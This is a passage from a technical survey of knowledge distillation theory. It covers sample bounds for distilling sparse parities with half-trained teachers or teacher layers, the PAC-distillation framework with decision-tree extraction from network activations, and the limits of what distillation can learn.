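Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that a half-trained teacher can reduce the number of examples. Their student has one hidden layer with m neurons, where m is roughly k2^k for a parity of k bits. It takes one gradient step on its hidden layer using the half-trained teacher, and then trains its output layer using the finished one. To reach a loss of ε with probability 1 − δ, it needs on the order of

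k² log(dm/δ) + 2^k d² k⁴ log(k/δ)/ε²

examples, where d is the number of input bits. The first term is the cost of finding the relevant bits. It is small because the half-trained teacher's correlation with each of them is at least on the order of 1/k. For d = 100, k = 6 and δ = 0.01, this term is about 550, ignoring constants. The second term is the cost of fitting the output layer once the hidden layer has picked out those bits.

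A student that trains only on the finished teacher needs at least on the order of

d^min(2c, k−1)

examples if the teacher's loss is about d^(−c), with c at least 1. The k − 1 comes from the statistical query bound for learning from labels. The 2c appears because an imperfect teacher may retain a faint correlation with the relevant bits. This correlation is no larger than roughly the teacher's loss, and detecting it takes about one over the loss squared examples. For 100 bits and k = 6, the lower bound is 10,000 examples if the teacher's loss is 0.01, and 10¹⁰ if it is 0.00001. A more accurate teacher can thus make the student's task harder.

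A factor of d² grows far more slowly than d^(k−1), but the other factors in the upper bound cancel this advantage at d = 100. With ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound is 8 × 10¹⁰ examples, more than the lower bound of 10¹⁰ for distilling from a nearly perfect teacher. At d = 10,000, the bounds are 8 × 10¹⁴ and 10²⁰. The theorem therefore describes how the two methods scale, and the evidence for an advantage at d = 100 comes from the experiments. The proof also assumes large batches, whereas the experiments used one example per step.

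### Short contexts in language models

Panigrahi and colleagues looked for a similar signal in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. They first trained it on sentences from an artificial grammar. The teacher had 32 attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, and the student had eight.

The teacher's reliance on nearby words was measured by hiding the neighbours of a missing word and recording how far the prediction changed. This reliance peaked after about 1,000 training steps, partway through a rapid drop in the loss, and fell as the teacher started to use longer contexts. Among students trained with one checkpoint in addition to the finished teacher, the most accurate used the checkpoint from step 1,000.

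In a BERT teacher trained on Wikipedia and books, reliance on nearby words also peaked partway through the drop in loss, and progressive distillation again improved the student's accuracy. Short contexts in language may be like single bits in a parity, something easy that a student can learn first. The timing of the best checkpoint supports this idea. But no theorem covers these experiments, and a checkpoint differs from the finished teacher in many other ways.

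### Using the layers of a finished teacher

Developers often publish only a model's final weights, and storing many checkpoints of a large model is expensive. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction*, Gupta and Karmalkar (2025) therefore looked for the easier signal inside the finished teacher.

When a teacher has learned a parity, its output doesn't reveal which bits are relevant, but its hidden layer does, because the weights on those bits are much larger than the others. Gupta and Karmalkar combine the hidden neurons' outputs using random coefficients, making one combination for each neuron in the student's hidden layer. These combinations correlate more strongly with relevant bits than with irrelevant ones. The student first trains its hidden layer to match them, then trains on the teacher's final output. A deeper student trains its layers in order, starting near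 the input. The method pairs each student layer with a teacher layer, so both networks need the same number of layers.

For parities of k bits, they proved that the number of examples the student needs is 2^O(k) times a polynomial in d and 1/ε. They compare this with the same lower bound of d^min(2c, k−1) for distilling from the final output alone. The theorem requires d to be at least on the order of k⁴. It probably doesn't cover their experiment, where k was 6 and d was 100, because 6⁴ is 1,296. In that experiment, a student with 100 hidden neurons learned the parity within two million examples, while a student trained only on the final output failed. Gupta and Karmalkar found that their method performed about as well as progressive distillation with a carefully chosen checkpoint.

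They also trained BERT students on Wikipedia for 24,000 steps, first on four of the teacher's intermediate layers and then on its final output. These students were more accurate than students trained only on the final output. On text from an artificial grammar, using several layers in order worked better than using only the last hidden layer. This suggests that the order of the layers matters, and that the gain doesn't come only from giving the student more numbers to match.

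### Learning from the teacher's weights

Boix-Adserà lets the learner use the teacher in any way. In his definition, a source class F contains the possible teachers and a target class G contains the possible students. An algorithm receives a teacher f from F, including its weights, and n unlabelled examples from an unknown distribution D. It must return a student g from G that, with probability at least 1 − δ, disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from D.

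PAC learning sets the same standard, but the learner receives only the labels f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), not f itself. In PAC-distillation, only the distribution is unknown. If F and G are the same class, the task is trivial, because the algorithm can return the teacher. The task is interesting when the student must have a different form, such as a smaller network or a decision tree that people can read.

Boix-Adserà calls F perfectly distillable into G if some algorithm can meet the requirement for every positive ε and δ. When this holds and the inputs can be listed one after another, ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 93 examples, however large F and G are. For comparison, the bound for learning a network with 1,000 weights from labels was about 222,000 examples.

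The proof arranges the inputs in finite sets X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, each containing the one before. Perfect distillability implies that for each set Xₘ, some student gₘ agrees with the teacher on the whole set. The algorithm draws n examples, finds the smallest set that contains them all, and returns that set's student. This student can have an error above ε only if more than ε of the probability lies outside the set. In that case, none of the n examples fell in a region of probability above ε. The chance of this is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most δ for the stated n.

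The proof shows that gₘ exists but gives no fast way to find it. For example, when the number of inputs is finite, as with 100-bit strings, the same argument implies that some student agrees with the teacher on every input, so the algorithm needs no examples. The only difficulty is translating the teacher into the student's form, which might take an exhaustive search for an arbitrary network.

The theorem doesn't apply when a student can't match its teacher exactly, and most small students can't. The learner can still aim for an error within ε of the best possible student's, but in Boix-Adserà's hard cases the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to both the number of possible inputs and 1/ε².

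### Extracting a decision tree from a network

Translation can be fast if the teacher computes something simple. Suppose a network's output depends on only k of its d input bits. Given two inputs with different outputs, a binary search over the bits where they differ can find one that the output depends on. For 100 bits, this takes about seven evaluations of the network. Boix-Adserà cites an algorithm that finds the whole function with about k log d + 2^k log(1/δ) evaluations. For six relevant bits out of 100, this is a few hundred, ignoring constants. By contrast, researchers conjecture that learning such a function from noisy labels takes on the order of d^k operations.

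Decision trees are harder. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on the answer until it reaches an output. The fastest known algorithm for learning an s-node tree on d input bits from examples takes time d^O(log s), which is more than polynomial. Evaluating a network that computes the tree doesn't make this easy in general, because finding the tree is still NP-hard. Boix-Adserà's algorithm therefore uses the network's internal activations.

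It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which states that simple weighted sums of a network's activations give the important features of the input. For a decision tree, the features are the conditions along each path from the root, such as "bit 3 is on and bit 7 is off". If φ(x) is the list of all the activations for input x, the assumption is that each of these conditions has a weight vector w of limited length such that w·φ(x) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then searches for the conditions:

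1. It lists every condition on a single bit and uses linear regression to test whether the activations represent it.
2. It keeps the conditions that pass, extends each by one more bit and tests the longer conditions in the same way, up to the depth of the tree.
3. It combines the surviving conditions into the tree that agrees best with the network.

The search stays manageable because activations of limited size can represent only a limited number of such conditions. For any input distribution, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. If the input bits are independent and random, the running time is polynomial even for deep trees.

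Boix-Adserà tested a version of the algorithm on residual networks trained to compute random trees over 100 bits. For trees of depth five, the algorithm tested about 540,000 of about 2.5 billion possible conditions and recovered trees that agreed with the originals on 97–100% of inputs. Keeping only the ten best conditions in each round lowered the agreement to 69–81%. These results suggest that the networks represented the conditions linearly, at least for small artificial trees.

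### Distilling a procedure on graphs

*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) extends this approach to problems on graphs, which consist of points joined by edges. In the procedures Le and Weber study, each point stores one bit and repeatedly updates it according to its neighbours' bits. For example, a procedure can find every point within two steps of a starting point by switching on the starting point's bit and then, in each of two rounds, switching on the bit of every point with a neighbour whose bit is on.

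A decision tree can describe the update rule, but Le and Weber prove that no decision tree of polynomial size can compute the answer to this two-step problem. They therefore distil the teacher into a graph neural network, which, like the procedure, repeats one update rule at every point. For each path in the rule's tree, they assume that the teacher's activations linearly represent the result of running the procedure with that path alone as the update rule.

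Under that assumption, polynomially many examples are enough. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in sⁿ and 2^(nrl), where n is the number of points, l is the number of rounds, and s and r are the size and depth of the rule's tree. With 16 points, two rounds and a tree of depth three, 2^(nrl) is about 8 × 10²⁸. Le and Weber describe the algorithm as efficient only for graphs of a fixed size, with a constant number of rounds and shallow trees.

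### Someone has to train the teacher

Training a teacher on labelled examples and then distilling it is a way of learning from labelled examples. If both stages take polynomial time, the function was efficiently learnable without distillation, because an improper learner may return any predictor, including the teacher. Distillation therefore cannot make a class of functions efficiently learnable if the hardness theorems for improper learning apply to that class. It can only transfer a function from a network that learned it to one that could not learn it directly.

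For the parity of six bits, the wide teacher had to search for the relevant bits, which the narrow student did not, and it used about ten million examples before its accuracy rose. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that width helps because different neurons search for these bits in parallel. For a parity over 50 of 100 bits, gradient descent with limited precision makes no progress at any practical width, so the student would have no half-trained teacher to learn from.

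PAC-distillation assumes that the teacher has already learned the function. Boix-Adserà trained his networks on between 100,000 and a million labelled examples before he extracted the trees. His theorem does not explain why gradient descent found a network that computes the tree, or why its activations represent the tree's conditions linearly. Le and Weber also start from a network that already computes the right answer.

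A teacher whose knowledge comes from somewhere other than final labels can help a student learn a function that the student couldn't learn from those labels alone. For example, someone who knows the hidden subset can write a parity network by hand, and a student could then learn the parity from that network's hidden layer. The labeller in Daniely's model similarly supplies intermediate steps that the final labels don't reveal. In both cases, the student can learn the function only because someone already knew part of the answer.
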